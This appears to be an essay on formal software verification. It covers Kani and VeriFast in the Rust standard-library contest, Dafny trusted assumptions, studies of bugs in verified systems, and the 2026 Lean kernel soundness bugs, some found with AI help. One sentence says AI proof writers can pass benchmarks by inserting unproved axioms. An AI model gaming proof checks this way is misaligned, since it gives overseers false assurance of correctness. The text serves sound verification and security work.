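In November 2024, AWS and the Rust Foundation opened a public contest to verify Rust's standard library. They divide the work into challenges, most of which carry a cash reward. In October 2025, the rewards ranged from $5,000 to $25,000. A committee reviews the solutions, and servers rerun the proofs after each change. Nearly all the challenges require proof that code is free of undefined behaviour, but not that it gives the right results.

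By October 2025, participants had solved nine of 27 challenges. Le Blanc and Lam, who solved one of them, report that six solutions used Kani, two used VeriFast, and one used random testing. In the library's core, 9,078 functions were unsafe or used unsafe code internally, and 361 of these (4%) had Kani contracts. By March 2026 there were 29 challenges, and the growth in handwritten contracts had levelled off.

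### Checking find with Kani

Kani is an open-source model checker from AWS. The programmer writes a proof harness, which looks like a test but covers many inputs at once. A harness for a Rust version of `find` might be:

```
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(9)]
fn check_find() {
    let a: [i64; 8] = kani::any();
    let key: i64 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(a.is_sorted());
    let r = find(&a, key);
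    if r >= 0 { assert!(a[r as usize] == key); }
    else      { assert!(r == -1 && !a.contains(&key)); }
}
```

`kani::any()` stands for every value of its type, and the `assume` line excludes unsorted arrays. Kani replaces each loop with a limited number of copies of its body, and a solver then looks for a counterexample, as it does for Dafny. Kani also automatically checks for integer overflow, out-of-bounds indexing and several kinds of undefined behaviour.

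If the check passes, `find` is correct for every key and every sorted array of eight elements. The limit of 9 allows loops to run up to eight times, and binary search needs at most four passes here. Kani reports a failure if a loop could run longer, so it would catch the endless loop in the version of `find` with `lo = mid`.

However, the result doesn't cover arrays of nine elements. Kani models machine integers exactly, so in principle it can detect the overflow in `lo + hi`. But the old version of `find` overflowed only on very large arrays, so this harness would never reveal the problem. The `assume` line is another risk, because if no array satisfied it, every assertion would pass without being checked.

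To cover loops of any length, programmers can give Kani loop invariants much like Dafny's. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, demonstrate this on a function computing the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. Its loop can run 93 times, and Kani couldn't finish the check within an hour by copying out the loop. With an invariant, the check took 0.54 seconds. But the solver couldn't prove that the result divides both inputs, even though this follows from the invariant. The team therefore weakened the postcondition to `result > 0`, which a function that always returned 1 would also satisfy.

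Some gaps remain even with contracts. Kani assumes that only one thread is running, and it can't follow calls into other languages unless the programmer supplies a model. The proof then depends on that model being correct. Kani also doesn't check Rust's aliasing rules, which restrict how different pointers may use the same memory. This is a large omission, because Delmas and colleagues call violations of these rules the primary class of undefined behaviour in unsafe Rust.

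Kani is still good at finding bugs that tests miss. In s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol, a tool that tries random inputs ran a function more than 16 million times without a failure, but Kani found a failure in 20 seconds. In Hifitime, a time library, a postcondition based on the documentation of a type's internal format exposed a sign error in a conversion function. An existing test required the wrong answer, so the developers had to correct both the test and the code.

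An AI coding assistant drafted the new Hifitime contracts, and a researcher reviewed them. Delmas and colleagues argue that nobody needs to trust such contracts, because Kani checks each one against the code. This check catches contracts that the code violates, but not weak ones such as `result > 0`. The three rejected contracts they describe don't test their claim, because two timed out and one failed to compile.

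### Nearly 12,000 verified functions

Contributors wrote only 725 Kani harnesses by hand in sixteen months, so the AWS team built Autoharness, which generates them. Each generated harness calls a function on arbitrary inputs and, if the function has no contract, checks only for undefined behaviour and similar errors. Autoharness produced 16,748 harnesses for a library of 33,955 functions. More than half of the functions it skipped were generic, meaning they work with many types of data, but Kani can check only one type at a time.

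Kani verified 11,970 of the generated harnesses. Cook and colleagues divide them as follows:

| Kind of function | With a contract | Without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 184 | 622 |
| Safe, but using unsafe code internally | 44 | 926 |
| Other safe functions | 67 | 10,127 |

Most of these functions contain no unsafe code, so their proofs mainly check the unsafe code in functions they call. The 622 unsafe functions without contracts are harder to interpret, because some may be harmless on any input while others may be dangerous in ways that Kani doesn't check, such as aliasing. A person has to work out which functions are dangerous.

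A failure can also be ambiguous. Rust's `Duration` type keeps its nanoseconds below one billion, but the integer field that stores them can hold larger values. Autoharness may therefore test a correct function with an invalid `Duration` and report a failure. The team labels such cases "needs contract".

The strongest results are for the functions that Kani checked against contracts, 295 through Autoharness and 694 through handwritten harnesses. Together they make up about 3% of the library. Cook and colleagues have also tried translating SAFETY comments into contracts with language models, but they haven't yet measured how accurate the translations are.

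### Linked lists in VeriFast

VeriFast is a deductive verifier, so, like Dafny, it relies on the programmer to write contracts and invariants and can cover inputs of any size. It uses separation logic, in which a condition can include the right to use a piece of memory. The formula p ↦ v means that address p holds the value v and that the current code owns that memory. P ∗ Q means that memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one part and Q true of the other.

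In a linked list, each element sits in a node that also holds the address of the next node. A much simplified version of the definition that VeriFast uses for Rust's `LinkedList` is:

```
Nodes(p) = if p is null:  the list is empty
           otherwise:     p ↦ (element, next) ∗ Nodes(next)
```

The list can't loop back on itself, because the repeated node would have to belong to two separate parts of memory. The function that adds a node to the front requires the caller to own the list and, separately, the new node. It guarantees that the new node comes first and that the list's length has grown by one. This notation could also express much of what `from_raw_parts` requires, including that the memory is initialized and that nothing else can change it.

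The proof holds for lists of any length. It covers 19 functions directly and implies that five more are safe. But it applies to an edited copy of the code, because VeriFast needs extra annotations and can't handle some Rust features, so a second tool has to prove that the original does nothing the copy couldn't do. VeriFast also doesn't fully check the aliasing rules, and the proof assumes the list uses Rust's global memory allocator.

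Le Blanc and Lam found that people mostly chose Kani when they could, because it is easier. VeriFast can also reason about threads, but neither of the two challenges on concurrent code has an accepted solution.

### No new memory bugs, but some false comments

The campaign has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability in the library. Cook and colleagues see this as evidence that Rust's existing tests work well. Le Blanc and Lam, who reported the same result in 2025, suggest that people trying to prove code correct may also be less likely to find bugs. The early targets were also often easy. In Le Blanc and Lam's challenge, which covered code that reinterprets data of one type as another, 67% of the functions that did this directly were trivially safe.

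The campaign found incorrect SAFETY comments through proofs in Flux, a refinement type checker for Rust. Kani proofs exposed errors in the documentation of when functions panic (stop with an error). VeriFast proofs revealed missing `unsafe` markings, and random testing found arithmetic instructions that gave wrong results. The library's maintainers fixed all of these.

Cook and colleagues say they badly underestimated how long it would take to reach agreement with other people. Technically simple changes to the compiler stalled because the team hadn't consulted the right groups early enough, and legal agreements with outside institutions took months.

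### Safety tags

A possible compromise between comments and formulas is to give each common safety condition a standard name. RFC 3842, one of the Rust RFCs (2025) in which people propose changes to the language, would add such names, called safety tags, to the standard library's unsafe functions. An earlier draft, *Pre-RFC: Safety Property System*, includes an example much like this one:

```
#[safety { ValidPtr(ptr) }]
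unsafe fn raw_get_work(ptr: *mut Self) -> *mut Work {
    #[safety { InBound, ValidNum }]
    unsafe { ptr.add(OFFSET).cast() }
}
```

The first tag means that callers must ensure the pointer is valid. The tags inside the function record that the programmer has considered the two conditions for calling `add`. Under *Pre-RFC: Safety Property System*, a project would define each tag once, with an English description that appears in the documentation. A tool would then check that, at every call, the programmer has addressed every tag of the called function.

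This would catch the omission in `bar`, because the alignment tag would be missing from the call. It would also standardize the wording of each condition, without requiring programmers to learn a logic. But the tool checks only that the programmer has listed a condition, not that it is true. Someone can write `InBound` next to a call that goes out of bounds, just as they can write a false SAFETY comment.

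Adoption has also been slow. *Pre-RFC: Rust Safety Standard*, written by RFC 3842's proposers about six months after that proposal, says that real projects would find tags difficult to adopt without first a common standard for safety comments and then a set of agreed keywords. The proposers hope eventually to convert the tags into contracts that verifiers can use. A proposed Rust Project goal for 2026 would begin by auditing the existing comments and drafting the standard, and it mentions RFC 3842 only as a possible later development.

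### Contracts in the Rust compiler

The Rust compiler already has its own experimental contracts, which Cook and colleagues credit partly to the campaign's early results. Programmers write `contracts::requires` and `contracts::ensures` above a function. As in C++26, a compiler setting determines whether the program checks them as it runs. The Rust Project warns anyone who turns the feature on that it is incomplete and may crash the compiler.

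The Rust Project plans to add type invariants and a way for outside tools to read contracts. A more recent change allows a `requires` clause to contain several statements, partly to prepare for conditions about ownership. In the source code for version 1.101 of the standard library, `new_unchecked` and `from_raw_parts` still have English "# Safety" sections and runtime checks, but no contract attributes. Cook and colleagues expect Rust to need additional notations for particular tools even if contracts become permanent, because VeriFast's ownership conditions go beyond ordinary true-or-false expressions.

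## Verified systems that failed at their edges

Some Kani proofs, like those for AWS's authorization engine, rely on handwritten descriptions of outside code. Anything a proof takes as true without checking is a trusted assumption. Programmers write some of these assumptions into the source code, but others appear nowhere in it, such as the assumptions that the compiler translates the program correctly, that the runtime (support code that allocates memory and reads files) works, and that the operating system and hardware behave as expected. A verifier also can't check whether a specification matches what people wanted.

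### One false axiom

Dafny offers three main ways to state something without proving it. Programmers can put the attribute `{:axiom}` on a lemma, so that Dafny accepts its postcondition without proof. They can put `{:extern}` on a method whose body is in another language, such as Java, so that Dafny uses only its contract. Or they can write an `assume` statement, which lets the verifier treat a condition as true from that point on.

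Suppose a program loads its price lists through a library that always sorts them. `Find` requires a sorted array. The programmer can't prove anything about the library, so she writes an axiom:

```
lemma {:axiom} AlwaysSorted(a: array<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
```

She meant the arrays that come from the library, but the lemma covers every array. Dafny will therefore accept this method:

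```
method Nonsense()
{
  var a := new int[2];
  a[0], a[1] := 5, 3;
  AlwaysSorted(a);
  assert a[0] <= a[1];
  assert 1 == 2;
}
```

The verifier's facts include a[0] = 5 and a[1] = 3, and the axiom adds 5 ≤ 3. No values satisfy all of these facts, so the solver can't find a counterexample to any claim, including 1 = 2.

A programmer is unlikely to write `Nonsense` in real code, but might mistakenly call `AlwaysSorted` before using `Find` on an array that a user typed in. The program would still verify, but a search for 5 in [5, 3] would return −1.

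### One wrong extern contract

Now suppose the team replaces `Find` with Java's own binary search and copies the old contract onto it:

```
method {:extern} JavaFind(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures -1 <= r < a.Length
  ensures r >= 0 ==> a[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
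```

The first `ensures` line is wrong. When the key is absent, Java returns −p − 1, where p is the key's insertion index. This is −1 only if the key is smaller than every element. For the array [3, 5] and the key 9, p is 2 and the result is −3.

Another method counts how often people look up each price. It keeps the counts in an array called `hits`, which is one place longer than `a`, and uses `hits[0]` for failed searches:

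```
var r := JavaFind(a, key);
hits[r + 1] := hits[r + 1] + 1;
```

Dafny proves from −1 ≤ r < a.Length that r + 1 is a valid position in `hits`. When the program runs, r is −3, which is outside that range, so r + 1 is −2 and the program crashes.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, distinguish assumptions that contradict logic from assumptions that are consistent but don't match the outside code. In one of their examples of a contradiction, a programmer means to declare a natural number below 10 but mistypes the bound as 0, and can then prove anything. As a safeguard, they suggest proving that at least one thing satisfies the assumption. The verified `Find` does this for `JavaFind` because it meets the same contract. The contract therefore can't make 1 = 2 provable, but this doesn't show that Java's code meets it.

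An extern declaration can introduce a false assumption even without a contract. Dafny assumes that a function always returns the same result for the same arguments. If a programmer declares an extern function `Now()` that reads the clock, Dafny will prove that `Now() == Now()`, although the clock may tick between the two calls. Monniaux and Boulmé show the same problem in Coq (now called Rocq) with a function that returns the next value of a counter on each call.

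### Listing the assumptions in a code base

The command `dafny audit` lists places where a proof relies on something Dafny hasn't checked. According to Dafny's reference manual, which describes the command as still under development, it reports these constructs:

| In the source code | What Dafny takes as true |
|---|---|
| A declaration with `{:axiom}` | Its postcondition |
| A declaration with `{:verify false}` | Everything about it, because Dafny skips it |
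| An `{:extern}` declaration with a contract | That code outside Dafny respects the contract |
| An `assume` statement | Its condition |
| A declaration with an `ensures` clause but no body | Its postcondition |
| A `forall` statement with no body | Its conclusion |
| A loop with no body | Its invariants, in the code after the loop |

It also lists methods that the programmer has allowed to run forever. Some benchmarks for AI-written proofs ban several of these constructs because a model can use them to pass without proving anything.

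By default, the audit finishes normally even when it finds assumptions, so it won't stop a build. With `--compare-report`, it compares its findings with a saved report and fails if they differ. If a team keeps that report with the source code, anyone who adds an axiom also has to update the report, where a reviewer will see the change.

The audit would list both `AlwaysSorted` and `JavaFind`, but it cannot detect that they are false. It would apparently miss `Now`, because the manual's list covers extern declarations only if they have a `requires` or `ensures` clause.

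Two other tools can expose some false assumptions. The experimental option `--test-assumptions` turns them into runtime checks where it can. The check on `JavaFind` would fail the first time Java returned −3. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* describes a technique, built into Dafny, that finds claims proved only because the assumptions contradict each other. This should flag the last line of `Nonsense`, but it wouldn't help with `JavaFind`, because that contract doesn't contradict anything.

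No list drawn from the source code includes faults in the compiler. Leino reports one such fault, in Dafny 4.4.0, in *Compilation of :| assume omitted*. His program sets y to 2, then tells Dafny to choose a new y equal to 3 and to assume that such a value exists, which is true. The program verifies, but the compiler leaves out the second step and the program prints 2 again.

### Three verified distributed systems

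The best-known evidence on where verified systems fail is a 2017 paper by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs about the hard part of such a system, its protocol, which is the set of rules the servers follow to keep their copies consistent when machines fail and messages arrive late.

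The researchers read the code and specifications, disturbed the network and the disk while the systems ran, and tried bugs they knew from other systems. They spent more than eight months searching and found 16 bugs:

| System | Verified in | Layer joining it to the outside | Verification tools | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Dafny | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Verdi | Coq | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | Coq | 3 | 0 | 1 |
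| Total | | 11 | 3 | 2 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no bugs in the systems' protocols, despite a specific search for them. IronFleet had no bugs in the layer joining verified and unverified code, and it also had the fewest unverified components.

### A partial read and a duplicated packet

One of Verdi's bugs crashed the server when a client's request arrived in pieces. The server used TCP, which delivers bytes in order but doesn't preserve the boundaries between messages. A call to `recv`, which reads from the connection, returns whatever has arrived so far. Verdi's unverified code assumed that one call would return one whole request, so it crashed when it tried to interpret a partial one. The remedy is to store the incoming bytes until the request is complete.

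Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, a simpler protocol that can lose, reorder or duplicate packets. Chapar promises causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues broke this promise with three clients, each connected to a different server:

1. Client A sets `key` to "NA", then changes it to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and responds by setting `key-effect` to "Reply".
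3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to C's server, which applies it again and changes `key` back to "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" from `key-effect` but "NA" from `key`.

C can see the reply but not the request that prompted it. Before applying an update, the server checks that it has already applied every update on which that one depends. An old update passes this check because everything it depends on arrived long ago. The published algorithm behind Chapar assumes a reliable network, which UDP is not. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the communication assumptions in their formal model hold. The theorem was therefore correct, but it didn't apply to the network the program used.

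One of the 11 bugs arose in verified code. A Verdi function that collected missing log entries called itself once for each entry. If a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up its stack memory and crashed the server that was collecting the entries. The proof treated memory as unlimited, much as the proof of `find` in the first section treated integers as having no maximum size.

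### Seven lines that the specification didn't need

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to detect repeated requests, a gap that matters to anyone who uses it as documentation. If a client sends "add one" to a counter, gets no answer and sends the request again, the server should count it once. IronFleet's code did detect repeated requests, but the program still verified after Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines. They also proved in Dafny that the specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter in any state.

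IronFleet's developers confirmed the facts but disagreed that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission, and that their definition of correctness did not include processing each request exactly once. They added a comment to the source code explaining what the specification doesn't cover. That seems sensible, and it means anyone relying on the proof must also read the comment.

Chapar's specification bug was a simple mistake. In a sample program for sharing photos, the code checks that a post exists and then asserts that the post exists, so the assertion can never fail. The assertion should have been about the photo.

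### A build tool that approved everything

IronFleet's package included a 64-bit copy of the Z3 solver with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed on startup. Dafny then printed its usual summary, which counted no errors, followed by a message that the prover had died. The build tool, NuBuild, stopped reading after the summary, so it reported that every program had verified, even one that asserted `false`, and built it.

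Neither fault involved the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs, though the Lean bugs in the next section do. The third tool bug was similar to NuBuild's. If a user interrupted verification on Linux or macOS, Dafny reported that the files had verified. The developers have fixed all three.

PK, a kit of simple tests written by Fonseca and colleagues, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. It also gives the verifier cases that should fail verification, and disables parts of the program to check whether it still meets the specification. PK has much less to test than a kit for the whole program would, because it concentrates on the joining layer, which is typically a few hundred lines in these systems.

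The study covers only three prototypes, and its counts depend on where the researchers looked. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are far larger and have many more users. But all four had protocol bugs, while the researchers found none in the verified prototypes in eight months of searching. This is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

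### Testing a verified compression library

A newer test gave much the same result. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the widely used compression format zlib, along with its proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026.

The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to a Claude agent. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, covering six parts of the library, and also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

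It did find one in Lean's runtime. When a program requests an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 to make room for a short header. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may read far more data than that into the array. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if the size recorded for its contents is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The bug is the same kind of mistake as the overflow in the docstring of `find`. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and so potentially any Lean program that lets an outsider choose the size of a byte array. A fix was awaiting approval when the blogger wrote.

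The second bug was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives, which also takes the claimed size from the file without comparing it with the file's real size. If the claimed size is several exabytes, the program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. The archive code had no theorems, so no proof had failed.

The project's own notes, *lean zip*, describe another weakness in the archive code. While the program extracts files, another user of the same computer could replace a newly created directory with a link to somewhere else, and the program would write there instead. According to the notes, preventing this requires operating system features that Lean's standard library doesn't provide.

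The clean result for the rest of the library is impressive, but it is probably due more to Lean than to the theorems. Lean's types rule out many memory errors, and the agent, which had no information about the proofs, attributed the result to the types. The original zlib is written in C, which lacks this protection. The release notes in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* include a recent fix for a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. Fuzzers of this kind mainly detect crashes, so they are a poor test of whether a program gives the right answer.

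### What the round-trip theorem leaves open

The right answer is the subject of lean-zip's main theorem. With shorter names, it is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data) (level)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
  decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

In words, if you compress less than a gigabyte of data at any level and then decompress it, you get the same data back. The blogger says this makes the two functions "entirely correct", then asks whether it does.

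A theorem that `decompress` recovers the original input to `compress` doesn't by itself show that the two functions work as intended. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, as would a pair that used a private format no other program could read. The theorem also doesn't specify what `decompress` does with data that `compress` did not produce, which is what an attacker would send.

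lean-zip's other theorems fill part of this gap. They cover the checksum and DEFLATE, the format of the compressed data inside a zlib file. For each compression level, a theorem describes the output as a particular sequence of encoded bits, with up to seven more bits to fill the last byte. This rules out the pair that does nothing, provided that the encoding defined in Lean really is DEFLATE.

Someone has to check that last point against the official DEFLATE standard, which is written in English. Senjak (2018), who formalized DEFLATE in Coq, described a well-tested formal version of the standard as his main contribution. He also proved, apparently for the first time, that decompressing compressed data returns the original. His priorities seem right, since a mistake in the formal standard could affect every theorem that mentions it.

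### CompCert: few axioms and many printing errors

CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, suggests that axioms are not the main danger in a verified program, though the examples in Dafny might suggest they are. CompCert has a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program, as long as the source has no undefined behaviour.

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the official version and two variants. They found no bugs in the verified parts, and none due to axioms or to the tool that turns Coq into runnable OCaml code. The bugs they list were in these places:

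- **Reading C.** Two bugs affected unusual programs. In one, a program defined a three-byte array `t`, then a four-byte `t` inside a function, and asked for the size of `t` on the same line. CompCert used the wrong `t` and answered 3.
- **Describing the processor.** A few descriptions of machine instructions were subtly wrong.
- **Writing assembly code.** Most of the bugs were here, in unverified code that expands and prints the final instructions. One version printed the operands of a rare instruction in the wrong order. A variant printed "and" where it meant "nand", which gives the opposite result.

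Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that researchers focus heavily on eliminating axioms, but that ordinary testing of the printing code would improve reliability more.

However, this record doesn't show that axioms are harmless, because CompCert's developers used them very cautiously. CompCert calls external OCaml code, for example to decide which values to keep in the processor's registers, but no axiom in CompCert states how that code behaves. Instead, verified code can check the results before relying on them.

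The same method works for `JavaFind`. If we delete its `ensures` clauses, Dafny can assume nothing about the number it returns. The program can then check the answer itself:

```
method CheckedFind(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  // requires and ensures: the same as for Find
{
  var s := JavaFind(a, key);
  var p := -s - 1;
  if 0 <= s < a.Length && a[s] == key { return s; }
  if 0 <= p <= a.Length
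     && (p == 0 || a[p-1] < key)
     && (p == a.Length || key < a[p]) { return -1; }
  r := Find(a, key);
}
```

If Java reports a position, the method checks that position. If Java reports that the key is absent, the method checks the elements on either side of where the key would go. Because the array is sorted, those two comparisons are enough to prove that the key is absent. For [3, 5] and 9, s is −3 and p is 2, the element before position p is 5, and the method correctly returns −1. If neither check passes, the method falls back on the verified `Find`.

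A few comparisons now replace the wrong contract, but Dafny still assumes that `JavaFind` finishes and doesn't change the array. For problems whose answers can't be checked so quickly, the contract has to stay as an assumption.

### What the documentation has to add

The contract of `find` replaced two sentences of its docstring, but a verified program needs some new sentences in return. A caller has to know what the proof assumes, and whether anyone has checked it. For `CheckedFind`, the documentation might include this:

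| Assumption | Who checked it |
|---|---|
| `JavaFind` finishes and leaves the array unchanged | A named programmer, from the source code of a stated version of Java |
| No other thread writes to the array during the search | Nobody here; each caller must ensure it |
| Dafny's compiler and runtime are correct | Nobody on the team, apart from running the program's tests |

`dafny audit` can supply part of the first column, but people have to write the second. "Nobody" is a useful entry. A line stating that the archive code had no theorems would have helped lean-zip's users.

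These entries need dates or version numbers, because a false assumption can be harmless for years and then start to cause harm. Several of CompCert's descriptions of machine instructions left out a register that the instruction overwrites. This seems never to have produced wrong code, because CompCert didn't keep anything important in those registers. But Monniaux and Boulmé point out that if a programmer had added a common optimization that does keep important values there, CompCert would have generated wrong code on some processors, even though all its proofs would still have held.

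## The 2026 Lean kernel bugs: when the checker is wrong

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a verifier or proof checker accept something false. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed a series of them in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks every proof. People had found several of them with the help of AI models. A kernel, which Dafny lacks, is supposed to be the part of a verification system least likely to fail, because it is small and only checks proofs.

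### A small kernel and a large solver

The correctness proof of `find` uses the fact that a[k] ≤ a[mid] for every position k before mid. In Lean, the proof of this fact is a piece of data called a proof term, which records the step "apply the sortedness condition to k and mid". The kernel checks that the step follows Lean's rules in the same way whether a person, a search tool or a language model wrote the term.

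Dafny sends the same claim to Z3 and accepts the solver's answer without checking it. It also relies on translating the program into the right formula. Suppose the translator left `lo` out of the `havoc` line in the Boogie code for `find`. The verifier would then assume that `lo` never changes, and even if Z3 worked perfectly, it would accept the false claim that `lo` is still 0 when the loop ends. For the array [3, 5] and the key 9, `lo` is actually 2.

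*HOL Light*, a presentation on the proof assistant of that name, argues that a prover is much more reliable if its correctness depends on only a small amount of code. One way to do this is for the prover to write out a proof that a simple, separate program can check. Lean does this, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that outside programs can check its exported proofs without trusting the rest of the system. In *The State of Lean* (January 2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, presented the small kernel and independent checking as strengths of the language.

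*Lean4Lean* (2024) is more cautious. It describes soundness bugs as rare, but says they tend to occur where there are few tests because the developer never thought of the error. It therefore calls for a return to independent checkers and contributes one, a second kernel written in Lean itself.

### Two bugs in July

*Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, describes the first of the summer's bugs, which that version fixed. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious meta program (a Lean program that constructs proofs) could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem.

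The exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a meta program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking suspicious proofs. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, and runs the kernel on the exported proof outside the sandbox, where the meta program can't interfere. It also checks that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement.

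Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have worked on the conjecture for nearly a century without settling it, but the kernel accepted Kumar's file.

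De Moura later wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in the Tildes forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, a statement that is never true and from which anything follows. The developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and the corrected version, 4.32.2, is dated the same day.

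The bug was in how the kernel handled nested data types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the definition of such a type with a simpler auxiliary one. A type can also have a parameter that appears in its name but not in its data, such as a currency label on a price stored as a plain number. The replacement dropped some of these parameters, so the kernel never checked them. Lean's ordinary front end does check them, so only a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel could exploit the gap. De Moura describes this as a mistake in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory.

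This bug was more serious than Hulin's, because it also worked against comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* says so directly.

### Why a second checker accepted the file

Nanoda is an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It did not have the Collatz bug, but a week-old version of it accepted Kumar's file.

That version had an unrelated bug. When a proof extracted a field from a structure, nanoda did not check the name of the structure's type. Kumar's file put the expression that exploited this bug in the place that the official kernel did not check. Placing the two exploits separately in the file would not have worked, because each checker would have rejected the one meant for the other.

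Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version of nanoda would have rejected the file. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz file, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. De Moura's March 2026 post *Who Watches the Provers?* had already discussed kernel bugs that people found in Rocq using Claude.

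### More fixes in August

After the Collatz file, the developers reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists 12 kernel changes. Five fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixed a possible soundness bug. Two of the five bugs affected comparator when it used only the official kernel. The other six changes mostly added precautionary checks.

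The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describes another round of bugs that came eleven days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of them using the company's internal models. The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Its test never accepts a false equality, but it sometimes misses a true one. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after matching A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal.

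A and C really are equal, but without the earlier matches the test might have failed on them, so its result depended on the order in which pairs were tested. A carefully built file used this to make the kernel generate an inconsistent rule for one of the file's data types, then derived False from that rule. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits. The developers replaced the groups with a plain record of each pair.

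Another bug was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a program must not be able to extract different data from them, but the faulty test allowed it to. A copy of the old test remained elsewhere in the kernel, and the developers had to correct it separately. Selsam also submitted an exploit for this bug, again generated by OpenAI's models.

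Two further problems were outside the kernel's own code, in the runtime and a library it depends on. Lean's runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory, and this count could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. An attacker could then corrupt memory and obtain a proof of False. The runtime bug that the test of lean-zip exposed was also an overflow. The second problem was in old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, which could give wrong results in rare cases.

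### What a second checker adds

The effect of these bugs on the other checkers varied:

| Fault | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz bug) | Not affected, though an old version had a separate bug | Affected |
| Test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| Groups of equal expressions | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Overflowing reference count | Not affected | Probably exposed, as it is written in Lean |

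Lean4Lean was written separately from the official kernel, but it had the Collatz bug because its treatment of data types was a port of the kernel's. Nanoda shared the mistake about propositions even though it is written in a different language.

Suppose two checkers each accept one in a million faulty proofs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a trillion. This calculation assumes that faulty proofs arrive at random, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. It doesn't hold when someone is searching for a faulty proof that passes both, because they need only one.

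A second checker still helps a great deal, because an attacker then needs either a bug that both checkers share or a different bug in each that the same proof can exploit. But neither checker tests whether the theorem states the right property, so both would accept a valid proof that a program meets a weak specification.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a series of increasingly strict checks, ending with comparator. It lists several things a user must still trust even after that check, including Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator itself and the wording of the theorem. The guide predates comparator's support for other kernels. The tool's page in Reservoir, Lean's package index, now lists nanoda as an optional additional kernel.

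The guide's definition of a malicious proof includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, but the guide also says that comparator should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. A team that lets a language model write its proofs would do better to treat any unreviewed ones as malicious and check them with comparator.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

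In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the error came from a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled code, not from a kernel bug.

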